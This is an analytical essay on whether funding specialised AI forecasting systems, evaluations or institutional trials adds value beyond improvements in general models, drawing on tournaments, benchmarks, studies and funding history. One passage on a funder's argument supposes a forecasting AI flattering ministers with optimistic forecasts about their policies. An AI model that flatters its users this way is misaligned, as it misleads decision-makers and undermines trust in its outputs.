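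ProofCouncil's lead of two problems could easily be luck. If two equally good systems differed on just two problems, one of them would win both half the time. ProofCouncil also had access to other models and spent 52 times as much as the plain entry. Jiang and colleagues warn that the results do not isolate the effect of a scaffold. A fairer comparison would give the plain model the same budget and a way to choose among its answers.

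*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports results from the previous batch, in June. ProofCouncil solved six problems for about $3,200 and lost another to a technical fault, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five for $117. Four months later, on the next batch, plain GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. The problems and grading had changed, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a new plain model roughly matched the old scaffold within months, and that the scaffold's developers stayed ahead by adopting the new model.

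*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that another scaffold, Ansatz, used GPT-6 Astra to solve eight of the October problems within its time limit and a ninth with extra time, although a language model rather than expert referees graded these answers. An experiment on the June problems suggests that such scaffolds help partly by having a separate checker review the work. Agents that reviewed their own steps rejected only 3 of 831, while a separate checker rejected 20 of the 206 accepted steps it reviewed. Forecasting scaffolds have no equivalent check, because a checker can find a factual mistake in a forecast's reasoning but can't tell whether the probability is right.

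OpenAI's own mathematical work suggests that elaborate scaffolds may soon be unnecessary for many problems. In September 2026 it used about 10,000 agents at once to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. In October it released hundreds of results on other open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to one agent. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The September problem may have been harder than the October ones, so comparing them doesn't measure how much of the agents' work a better model replaced.

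### Which features might predict a lasting lead

These cases can't show how often specialised systems become obsolete. BloombergGPT and Medprompt are well known partly because general models clearly overtook them, and the best weather and protein systems because they succeeded. Many other specialised systems failed without attracting attention, or still do a narrow job well, and are never cited as examples.

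Li and colleagues' finance study reduces this problem a little, because it covers eight datasets from a range of tasks. Small models trained for a single task clearly beat GPT-4 on three datasets, clearly lost on two and scored within about two points of it on the other three. Judging by BloombergGPT alone would therefore understate how well specialised finance models performed in 2023, although newer general models may have closed the remaining gaps.

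The cases do suggest some features to look for.

| Field | Main data | Output | When the answer is known | Do general laboratories train for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance text | Mostly web text | Text | Immediately | Yes, as part of language training |
| Medical exams | Public text | A choice of answers | Immediately | Yes, as part of reasoning |
| Weather | Measurements | Grids of numbers | Within days | In separate models |
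| Protein structure | Sequences and measured structures | 3D coordinates | Immediately, for known structures | In separate models |
| Research mathematics | Mostly public text | Proofs | Often quickly, with a proof checker | Yes |
| World events | Mostly public text | Probabilities | After days to years | Probably to some extent |

#### Data

For specialised systems, unusual data seem to matter more than private data. Bloomberg had a large private archive, but its own writing made up only 0.7% of BloombergGPT's training text, while web pages made up 42%. Protein researchers rely heavily on public databases, but a model can't learn to predict protein structures from ordinary text alone.

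Most evidence about world events is public text, which general models already read well. They may do less well on forecasts based on an organisation's own records. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Forced Outage Risk Prediction* (2026) found that small statistical models trained on data from one region predicted power cuts better than language models did. The language models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so the gap may be smaller with current models.

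#### Output

A language model can easily write a probability, but not a weather map or the coordinates of a protein. In this respect, yes-or-no forecasting resembles finance text and medical exams, where general models quickly caught up with specialised ones. Forecasting whole distributions is slightly more like weather prediction. More capable models sometimes did worse at it in the epidemic experiments, and a specially trained model stayed ahead at predicting the size of share-price moves.

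#### Feedback

Feedback is fast in both groups of fields. Exam answers and known protein structures are available immediately, and weather forecasters have decades of records to learn from as well as new results every day. The history of these fields therefore can't show whether slow feedback would help specialised systems keep a lead in long-range forecasting.

#### Training by general laboratories

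Laboratories have a reason to keep some skills out of their general models. When Liu and colleagues trained a general model to work with proteins, its accuracy on a set of general-knowledge and reasoning questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. A separate protein model already avoids this loss, though a better training method might too.

General AI labs have less reason to build a separate model for forecasting, because it depends on search, reading and reasoning, which they already want to improve. Of these fields, mathematics is probably the closest precedent for forecasting scaffolds, so their developers may stay ahead by adopting each new model, but at a much higher cost per answer.

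## Benefits that a rise in accuracy does not bring by itself

Dedicated work might still be valuable even if general models soon matched its accuracy. Tournaments and benchmarks score forecasts on questions chosen by somebody else, most of which resolve within months. They don't measure how well a system picks questions, forecasts events decades away or helps people make decisions. Better general models may improve all of these too, so whether dedicated work adds anything beyond them matters here as much as it does for accuracy.

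### Writing the questions

In late 2025, Good Judgment gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok a detailed prompt asking them to write forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. Adler (2025), in *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, concluded that the models "have a very long way to go". ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia can veto Security Council decisions. Gemini assumed that exact casualty figures were available. Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without explaining how to measure them, and Grok often wrote questions that nobody could resolve until long after the fighting ended.

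Adler leads Good Judgment's question team and admits a personal stake in whether AI can do the job. The article gives no scores, and nobody compared the questions with human-written ones in a blind test. The faults are specific enough to be believable, but they come from one prompt on one difficult topic.

A purpose-built system from FutureSearch did much better that autumn. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software starts from a news article or company report. One agent searches the web and proposes rough questions, and another adds exact resolution criteria. Further agents check whether each question is worthwhile, unambiguous and possible to resolve automatically. The software kept 1,499 of 14,073 questions, about one in nine.

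A human forecaster checked 100 of the system's questions and found three that should be annulled, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that about 4% of the questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the system may be no better than Metaculus's human writers. Outside experts rated 149 of the questions. They accepted about three-quarters, called 17% trivial or uninteresting and rejected 8% as flawed.

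Bosse and colleagues probably got different results from Adler largely because their system searched the web and discarded weak draft questions. Without research, models tended to write questions about events that were no longer possible, such as a space launch already postponed to the following year. General agents can now search and check their own drafts, and Bosse and colleagues published their prompts, so general progress should soon supply most of this benefit, if it hasn't already. Repeating Adler's exercise with a current agent and blind judges would be an easy way to test this.

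Choosing questions that matter to a particular decision is harder to automate. Bosse and colleagues treated relevance to decisions as a secondary goal because it depends on who is deciding. Their system often generated questions about whether a large institution would do something within three months of announcing it, and the answer was almost always no. A ministry could describe its problem to a general chatbot as easily as to a specialised tool, but nobody has measured which would produce more useful questions.

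Good questions can also improve the forecasts. For 500 of the questions, Bosse and colleagues had a model write three to five subquestions and forecast those first. The Brier score for the main questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Part of the gain may come from fresher news, since the research on the subquestions took place two days later.

### Events with little or no feedback

Alexander asked two purpose-built systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. People in his movement were putting much of their money and energy into such a treaty, and he rejected both forecasts. He argued on Astral Codex Ten that superforecasters prove their skill on questions such as who will win the next election, and that this question was too different. He added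 that AI experts had sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters had. He admitted that it looked bad to urge others to trust AI forecasters and then dismiss the first forecast that challenged his own views.

The evidence on experts is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 superforecasters and experts made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But experts may have been more accurate on the AI questions, and the comparison covers only near-term questions.

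A single outcome would hardly show whether the 1% forecast for the treaty was better than, say, an advocate's 10%. If no treaty is signed, the 1% forecast beats the advocate's by only 9.5 head-to-head points. If the true chance for events of this kind were 10%, it would take about 30 independent cases without a success before the chance of such a run fell below 5%, and there will not be 30 comparable treaties.

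ForecastBench's market questions come closer to testing judgment about novel, one-off events, which the Forecasting Research Institute says they often require. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on these questions in July, but it could see a market or crowd forecast for each one, and much of its accuracy came from those forecasts. Nobody can offer comparable guidance on most unprecedented events.

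General models will produce long-range forecasts as readily as specialised ones, and for years nobody will know which forecasts are better. Dedicated work can produce a dated record of forecasts made before the events, which later models can't easily replace. The institute could score the 2022 forecasts only because it had collected them at the time. A model released in 2030 will probably have been trained on accounts of what happened in 2027, so asking it to "forecast" 2027 would prove little.

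#### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is useful for a decision when it is causal, meaning that it isolates the effect of the choice. Alexander's example is a party choosing between a socialist and a moderate candidate. A model might predict that the party would nominate the socialist only in an economic crisis, when voters would turn against the government anyway. It could then give the socialist a 90% chance of winning if nominated and the moderate 50%, even if the moderate would do better under any given economic conditions.

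Prediction markets have trouble with causal questions because they can only pay out on what happens. An AI system can be told to answer them. After Alexander sent FutureSearch a draft of his post, the company added causal conditional forecasts as a feature. If FutureSearch can add this so easily, general AI companies can too, and users can already put the same instruction in a prompt.

AI forecasters can fail to follow the instruction in a conditional question, which asks how likely an outcome is if some condition occurs. In July 2026 Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, asked experts, FutureSearch and Preseen for conditional forecasts. In at least one case, FutureSearch's written reasoning failed to assume that the condition had occurred. Better general models may make fewer such mistakes, but the accuracy of conditional forecasts will remain hard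 to check, because if a government adopts a policy, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Bosse and colleagues call conditional questions perhaps the most promising next step for their question-writing system.

### Cheap forecasts

FutureSearch's system answered one question for $8, and Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters would charge tens of thousands of dollars to answer it. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files.

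These savings are large compared with hiring people, but much smaller compared with using a plain model. Reading Amharic is a general skill, and anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot for a probability. Alexander suggests a short prompt for doing so and estimates that the results are 9 to 12 months behind those of the specialised systems. Good scaffolds can also cost less than $8 per question. Metaculus found that the top 15 prize winners in fall 2025 spent about $1.40 per question, and the lower half of the winners spent about $0.50.

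A lead in accuracy helps only the people who can use the system while the lead lasts, and access was limited in July 2026. FutureSearch's system was the only specialised one Alexander knew of that was open to the public, and Preseen had a waiting list. Alexander expects the large AI companies to copy the startups' work and build it into products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which would reach far more people.

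### People forecasting with AI

Human forecasters may still be useful after AI beats them on accuracy in contests, because forecasting involves many tasks, including choosing questions, finding comparable cases, reading sources, weighing evidence and explaining the result. AI may take over some of these long before others, much as cars had driver assistance before they could drive themselves. During that period, tools that help people and AI work together could make the combination more useful than either alone.

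The best-known trial supports part of this argument. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. One group's assistant had instructions to forecast like a superforecaster, and another's had instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group got a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24 to 28% over the control group.

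The instructions therefore made little difference, which suggests that most of the benefit came from access to a better general model. But one unusual question strongly affected this result. When that question is excluded, the superforecasting assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the deliberately bad one by 29%, so good design may have helped. The trial compared people using different assistants, so it can't show whether people improved on the assistants' own forecasts.

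A later pilot study, Ming's *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), did make that comparison. Small teams discussed Polymarket questions, with or without an AI model, before each member gave a forecast. Ming then sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
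| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The people with AI averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than those without it and much worse than the AI alone. Most of them would have done better to submit the model's forecast unchanged. The nine who reasoned with the AI beat all four models, the best of which scored 0.046. But Ming identified this group only afterwards, and its members may have come from as few as three teams. The nine also scored higher than other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and taking other people's perspectives.

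Ming also tried an assistant designed to ask questions and withhold answers. Nine of its 30 users reasoned with it in the productive way, compared with nine of 42 in the main study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Users rated it about 1 or 2 out of 10. Design might improve how people use AI, but this is weak evidence that it does.

Other studies disagree about whether combining people and AI helps:

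- In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), researchers combined human and AI predictions about how new ventures would do. No combination of a person and a model beat the best model alone, although the people and models did not work together.
- *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts, in which mixed groups of people and models beat groups of either kind alone. The models were more accurate individually, but the people's answers were more varied.
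- *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a field experiment in retail, where automated forecasts did best for uncertain, short-term demand and human input helped in stable, long-term settings.

The same paper describes a bakery where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste but also lowered sales, possibly because the bakery ran out of bread more often. An accurate forecast can still lead to a worse decision if the user doesn't allow for what each kind of error costs.

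Good Judgment argues for combining superforecasters with AI, which would also keep its business useful. Its position is reasonable as long as people and AI make different mistakes, but the trials don't show how long that will last. General models already serve as assistants to forecasters. Dedicated work could add a better way of working with them, but this remains almost untested.

### Bright Line Watch's experiment

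Institutions have begun to publish AI forecasts alongside human ones. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) compares forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch with those of political scientists and the Metaculus community. The forecasts are about whether particular threats to American democracy will occur, such as a president suspending the right to challenge detention in court.

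The AI systems were useful for finding events that had already happened. Preseen and FutureSearch found that a former vice admiral had filed to run for Congress in January, less than six months after leaving active duty. This met the criteria for one question, but the Metaculus community still gave the event 7%. FutureSearch also found a government contract that led Metaculus to resolve a second question as Yes. Both systems cited cases that led Metaculus to annul a third question, because its human-written criteria had misdescribed how the government approves mergers.

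But in four other cases, Preseen, FutureSearch or both gave high probabilities because of evidence that Bright Line Watch did not think met the criteria.

| Event in 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior officer joins a campaign | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| Large contract after a political donation | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Yes |
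| State loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Open |
| Investigation of a leading opposition figure | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Open |
| Government alters or delays a major economic statistic | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Open |
| Official orders police to ignore a court | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Open |

If people had not checked the evidence, a reader might have taken all of these high figures at face value. They could check it because the systems wrote out their reasoning, which readers can search in Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The median AI forecast correlated much more strongly with Metaculus for 2027–2028, when nothing could have happened yet, than for 2025–2026 (0.88 compared with 0.30). Most of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about what had already happened and whether it counted, not about the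 future.

The experiment included no plain model, so it can't show whether purpose-built systems were needed. Mantic's purpose-built system missed both of the events that resolved as Yes, so being purpose-built was not enough to catch them. A general agent with web search might have found the same evidence if asked whether each event had already happened. The 2025–2026 questions close at the end of December 2026 and will allow a first comparison of accuracy.

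Publishing forecasts also doesn't mean anyone will act on them. De Neufville thinks it may be harder to work out how to use forecasts than to make them accurate. Alexander is pessimistic about public debate because people still post false claims that the capable chatbots on their phones would quickly correct. If the problem is that people won't ask or listen, neither a better scaffold nor a better general model will fix it. Work with particular institutions might, but Bright Line Watch's project is too recent to show any effect on decisions.

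### Whether benchmarks make laboratories work on forecasting

Evaluation could have a wider effect than any tool if it led general laboratories to improve their own models' forecasts. If a benchmark caused plain models to improve by 1.0 points a month instead of 0.9, the extra gain would add up to 65 point-months over three years, less than a quarter of the 288 from a scaffold that always adds 8 points. But everyone who uses a plain model would benefit, not just the scaffold's customers.

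AI laboratories are paying attention to forecasting benchmarks. In *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds invited outside developers to enter systems every two weeks, starting in October 2025. By January xAI's entry shared second place, and Google DeepMind entered later. Lightning Rod Labs quotes OpenAI's head of applied research, Boris Power, calling Prophet Arena "the only benchmark that can't be hacked", though the company had an interest in praising a benchmark it had just topped. Smaller research teams also use these benchmarks. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, for instance, reports results from three weekly FutureX rounds in September 2026 and from ForecastBench.

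None of this shows that a benchmark changed how a laboratory trains its general models. xAI's interest in prediction began before ForecastBench opened to outsiders. The blog post *Foresight Is Not Intelligence* (September 2025) criticises Elon Musk for calling the ability to predict the future "the best measure of intelligence" when he promoted Grok 4's results on FutureX. FutureX might have prompted that interest, or xAI might have already cared about prediction and used whichever benchmark made its model look good. An entry with a scaffold is also weak evidence of how the underlying model was trained.

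Musk's comment suggests one reason laboratories might work on forecasting without outside encouragement. Bosse and colleagues likewise describe forecasting as a robust measure of general intelligence. A laboratory that used forecasting questions to measure general intelligence might also improve its models' general reasoning. If so, the benchmark would not advance forecasting ahead of other capabilities.

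ForecastBench's planned percentile questions could be used to test whether competing on the benchmark speeds up improvement in forecasting. More capable models have sometimes done worse at such forecasts, for example on epidemics, so general progress alone may not bring quick improvement. If competing does help, models from competing laboratories should start improving faster on percentile questions once these count towards the ranking. They should improve less on similar tasks that no public leaderboard scores, and models from other laboratories should show no such change. If all models improve together on both kinds of task, general progress is the likelier cause.

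Laboratories that choose to compete may have been planning forecasting work anyway, so the comparison should include their rate of improvement both before and after the new questions. Direct evidence would be stronger, such as a laboratory disclosing when and why it first trained on forecasting questions, or which internal targets it took from public benchmarks.

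## Who already pays, and what a further grant would change

If an investor or an AI company would have paid for the work anyway, a grant only makes it happen sooner. How much a grant changes therefore depends on who else is funding AI forecasting and what work they fund.

### Investors, trading firms and AI laboratories

Mantic raised $4 million in August 2025 from the London venture capital firm Episode 1, the trading firm DRW and several individuals, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). Eight months later, Sooth Labs, a new company started by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) lists Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, among Sooth's backers. The company wants to help businesses forecast geopolitical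 and market events.

The investment firm South Park Commons led Preseen's seed round in July 2026. Agarwal (2026) explains the firm's reasons in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* but does not give the amount. At the time, Preseen had two founders and was running pilots with a financial data and media company, some of the world's largest hedge funds and another asset manager.

A good forecaster can also raise money by trading. Agarwal writes that Preseen co-founder Theo Summer turned $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, before Preseen was a company. Alexander reported on Astral Codex Ten that FutureSearch told him it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. Both figures come from the firms themselves. Summer would have had to double the money about every two weeks, which probably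 takes luck as well as skill, and people who tried the same thing and lost everything have no reason to publicize it.

Even if the figures are right, trading can pay for only a limited amount of work. Summer told Alexander that he could not repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken the easy profits on Kalshi and similar systems were starting to compete for the rest.

Larger companies pay for forecasting out of their own budgets. Bridgewater built the AIA Forecaster, and xAI and Google DeepMind have submitted systems to ForecastBench. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also donate the model credits that Metaculus gives to outside developers in its bot tournaments.

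All of Preseen's pilots are in finance or financial data, and Sooth is also aiming at businesses. These customers want accurate forecasts of events that move prices, mostly within months, and they gain most when their competitors don't have the same forecasts. Private money therefore funds work on short-range accuracy well, but it gives firms much less reason to publish their best forecasts or to work on questions that will resolve in 2035.

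Agarwal argues that Preseen's lead will last because general models don't automatically get its data. The company collects procurement records, satellite images, diplomatic flight patterns and enrolments at international schools, and it learns from every question that resolves. Agarwal says its system flagged unusual Russian flights in December 2025, before any published report of them. As an investor, Agarwal has an interest in the argument, but the part about data is plausible, since a general laboratory is unlikely to track school enrolments for forecasting.

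The same article contains evidence that much of the tool's success came from improvements in general models. Summer had built a similar tool on GPT-4 but abandoned it because the model made too many mathematical errors. In 2025 he rebuilt it with the same idea and newer models, and won Metaculus's fall tournament.

### A forecasting fund that closed

Philanthropic funding, by contrast, was shrinking. Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, issued a *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting and for tools that support sound reasoning. It planned grants totalling about $8–10 million, typically between $100,000 and $1 million each. Applications closed in early February 2026, and on 25 February the organisation announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned.

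The fund has been inactive since 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as one for work on transformative AI. In September the startup Lightning Rod announced $1.6 million in grants from Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy. According to Lightning Rod's *The Future is the Label*, the company will use the money to improve its Foresight forecasters for high-stakes decisions and to support a platform that turns messy data into training environments.

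The fund's closure is poor evidence that Coefficient Giving now thinks dedicated forecasting work adds nothing. It gave no reason in its public notices. It may have closed the fund because it expected general models to make the work unnecessary, but it already expected this when it offered the money. In the call for proposals, it predicted that frontier models might match superforecasters before 2030 without any special training or design. It went on to fund a company that trains specialised forecasters.

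Some smaller projects have lost support or stopped. In *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) mentions that a grant related to his forecasting newsletter will not be renewed. QURI, a nonprofit that built estimation tools such as Squiggle, has stopped developing new software after about seven years but will maintain its key existing tools.

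Other philanthropic money may replace the funding that has gone. EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, is starting a Transformative AI Fund that lists forecasting among the fields it will support. It expects much more philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks there are too few organisations to use it. If so, a grant to an established team may replace one that another donor would have made. A grant that helps a new team form would be more likely to add something.

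### What the hobbyists' results mean for a funder

Metaculus reports that seven of the ten most successful bot makers in spring 2026 were hobbyists, including two of the top three. They were competing for a share of $50,000. Metaculus also makes it easy to start by offering a 30-minute walkthrough for setting up a bot, donated model credits, and free news searches. In the fall 2025 survey, the hours developers spent on their bots had almost no correlation with their scores (r = 0.08).

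If a hobbyist with a few free evenings can match a funded company, a grant for a better scaffold may add little, because others could soon reproduce the scaffold.

The results don't support the strongest version of this claim. Companies did well in spring, when bots from Preseen, Mantic and Cassi took second, fourth, fifth and sixth place. Hobbyists could fill most of the other top places partly because so many of them entered. The survey correlation is also a poor guide to the value of effort, because most respondents were prize winners. If extra hours mainly turn bad bots into decent ones, a survey of people who built decent bots won't show the benefit. Hours also leave out the money spent on data and model calls.

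Another reading is that small prizes buy a lot of work. The spring tournament attracted 111 outside bots and awarded about $450 per bot on average, though only the most successful developers received anything. If each bot took 40 hours to build, Metaculus paid an average of about $11 an hour. Sooth's $50 million would cover Metaculus's annual prizes of $175,000 for more than 280 years.

But the best developers may not come for the prizes. Bots can't win prizes in the Metaculus Cup, yet Preseen, Mantic and Cassi all entered it. They may value the public record more than the money. Summer won a tournament, quit his software job and had venture funding within a year, and Agarwal gives Preseen's published scores as a reason for investing. The tournament's questions, deadlines and independent scoring may therefore add more than its prizes do. Metaculus could test this by halving the prize money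 for one season and counting how many strong teams stayed.

The two readings are compatible. Paying one team to work longer on its scaffold may achieve little, while a public contest lets many teams try different ideas and shows which ones work. Both points give a funder reason to be wary of choosing a single scaffold developer in advance.

### Two arguments for funding

Lukas Finnveden's essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) advises people not to compete with AI companies on agents that those companies will build anyway. Finnveden also contributed substantially to Coefficient Giving's call for proposals, which applies a similar principle to its work on sound reasoning. The call assumes general progress and seeks things that AI companies may not provide by default.

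Coefficient Giving argues in its call that companies have good reason to remove glaring mistakes, such as invented court cases, because customers notice them, but less reason to remove subtle errors that don't hurt sales. Its example is flattery, since users often like a model that agrees with them. Forecasting could have the same problem. A system that gave ministers optimistic forecasts about their own policies might please them for years before anyone could check its accuracy.

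It is hard to know in advance what companies will leave undone. Causal conditional forecasts, for example, looked neglected until FutureSearch quickly added them. Finnveden's principle works much better where there is a lasting reason for neglect, such as slow feedback or customers who can't recognise a good product, than where the only reason to expect neglect is that nobody has built the product yet.

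Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that even short speed-ups are worthwhile if they come at a critical time. They expect the smallest speed-ups for the most profitable tools.

Since they wrote, general-purpose forecasting has moved closer to that group. Sooth, Preseen and Mantic now have investors, so a grant for the same kind of product might bring it forward by only weeks or a few months. The argument is still strong for tools that hedge funds don't need. It also depends on somebody using the tool during the critical months, which critics of forecasting grants doubt will happen.

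### The case against forecasting grants

The sharpest criticism is *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post by Marcus, who was the top forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year. He estimates that the effective altruism movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, which he argues is enough to expect visible results. Donors can point to hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria, but he knows of very little evidence that forecasts have led to better decisions.

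Marcus also argues that the market would have paid for forecasting platforms without donors, since Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars. If forecasts were useful, he would expect most of the money to go to teams answering important questions, but much of it has gone to platforms and tools. He compares forecasting to blockchain, whose supporters keep looking for problems it could solve.

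In *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, declares his interest and replies that the institute's work has informed AI companies' safety policies, senior US national security officials, and research at American and British agencies. He says he can't publish most of the details. One public example is a set of grants for better AI benchmarks. The institute's forecasters had predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and Coefficient Giving told the institute that this prediction helped inspire the grants.

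Rosenberg thinks forecasting research should be compared with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also hard to trace. He concedes that its impact has been far from what he hoped and he is unsure whether it will be large enough in future.

Influence can also do harm. A commenter pointed out that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI at only about 1%, and argued that advice based on a figure that low could make companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg replied that the institute's work on these policies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. His reply answers the complaint, but the examples he can publish are still clearer evidence of the institute's influence than of any benefit from it.

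Most of the projects that Marcus lists were built around human forecasters, so their record is only partly relevant to AI. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster, and to let officials use confidential documents that they would not show to a crowd of forecasters. Use should now rise quickly if cost and delay were the main obstacles, but cheaper forecasts will make little difference if officials ignored earlier ones because they didn't know how to use them.

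In the comments on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for predicting the results of social science research, suggested a way to measure the benefit of forecasting. An organisation could track the percentage of its spending that is informed by forecasts, and then how much the forecasts change those spending decisions. She knew of no randomised trials of this kind, though she was working on one. Marcus was sceptical of arguments that multiply a small percentage by a large budget. Vivalt replied that she meant organisations to record the percentage rather than guess it.

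### Three grants of $1 million

A funder with $1 million, the upper end of Coefficient Giving's typical grant range, could spend it on a better scaffold, a live evaluation with new human forecasts, or trials inside a public institution.

| | Better scaffold | Live evaluation | Institutional trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else would do it? | Startups, trading firms, hobbyists and general laboratories | Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, in part | A few researchers |
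| How soon? | Within months | Already under way for short questions; perhaps never for some others | Probably years |
| How long would the gain last? | Until a rival or a newer model catches up | As long as new systems can be tested against the forecasts | As long as the institution keeps using what it learned |

The entries for timing are judgments based on the funding record, and the calculations below use assumed figures to show what matters most.

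#### A better scaffold

The best purpose-built systems already add perhaps 8 points to a plain model. For people who can use those systems, a new scaffold adds something only if it is better than they are. If a grant funds a scaffold that is 2 points better, and a rival catches up after four months, the grant adds 2 × 4 = 8 point-months.

Releasing the scaffold for free would help people who can't get access to the startups' systems. But free scaffolds already exist, including the code for nostreambot, which came 11th in the spring tournament. The grant would add only the new scaffold's improvement over the best free one.

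A grant would achieve more if the funder chose a neglected problem. For example, the scaffold might correct forecasts of epidemics and other fast-growing series, on which newer models have sometimes done worse. If nobody else would fix the problem for two years, the same 2-point gain would add up to 48 point-months, six times as much. But fewer people would need these forecasts, and a general AI laboratory could fix the problem sooner than expected.

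#### A live evaluation with fresh human forecasts

Metaculus already compares Pro forecasters with bots, and the Forecasting Research Institute planned to survey superforecasters again in fall 2026. Coefficient Giving therefore set a high standard for new accuracy benchmarks, asking applicants to show how theirs would improve on existing ones. Paying for another round of similar questions would add little.

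A much larger round could still measure the gap between bots and Pros more precisely than current tournaments can. With 99 questions in spring 2026, the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 13 times as many questions, or about 1,300. If the whole $1 million went to paying ten professionals to answer them, it would allow about $77 per forecast.

To learn what scaffolds add, a funder could freeze several and rerun each with every new general model, alongside the same model without a scaffold. This would be more useful than knowing the exact gap between people and AI, because it would directly measure whether the scaffolds' gains were shrinking. It also needs no human forecasters, so the grant could instead pay them to forecast questions that tournaments rarely ask, such as those that take several years to resolve. Later models can't replace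 a record of those human forecasts, so it would stay valuable even if AI had far surpassed people by the time the questions resolved.

An evaluation could also improve the general models. Slightly faster progress could bring each user 65 point-months over three years, so even a 10% chance of it would be worth an average of 6.5 point-months per user. That is close to the 8 from the ordinary scaffold, and plain models have far more users.

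The 10% is a guess. Coefficient Giving worried about the same mechanism, since benchmarks and training data might speed up AI in general, but judged that the benefits probably outweighed the risk, partly because the sums were modest. A funder who agrees that $1 million is too little to speed up AI noticeably can't also count on it to improve every plain model.

#### Trials inside a public institution

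A ministry or aid agency could randomly assign proposals to come with forecasts from a plain model, forecasts from a specialised system, or no forecasts. Staff would record their decisions before and after seeing the forecasts. The trial would show whether forecasts change decisions and whether the specialised system's extra accuracy makes any difference to those decisions.

Private firms have little reason to test whether dedicated forecasting work adds anything beyond general capability scaling. Their pilots are with financial companies, which can judge forecasts by the profits they make from them and would rather not publish what they learn. The Forecasting Research Institute works with public agencies but keeps most details of that work confidential. Vivalt's trial may answer part of the question, so a funder should find out what it covers before making a grant.

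Vivalt's approach gives a rough idea of what the trial would have to achieve. If an agency spends $1 billion a year, and forecasts inform 1% of that spending and make it 5% more effective, the benefit is $500,000 a year. The grant would then pay for itself if it made the agency start using forecasts two years earlier. If forecasts informed 10% of the spending, starting a little over two months earlier would be enough. There would be no benefit if staff read the forecasts but didn't change their decisions, however accurate the forecasts were.

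The lessons an agency learns about asking questions and checking answers should still apply to newer models, so this gain depends less on staying ahead of general AI progress. But finding a willing agency, running the trial and changing procedures could take two years, which is too long for anyone who expects the most important decisions about AI to be made in 2027. A scaffold could be ready within months, and an ordinary tournament takes only a season.

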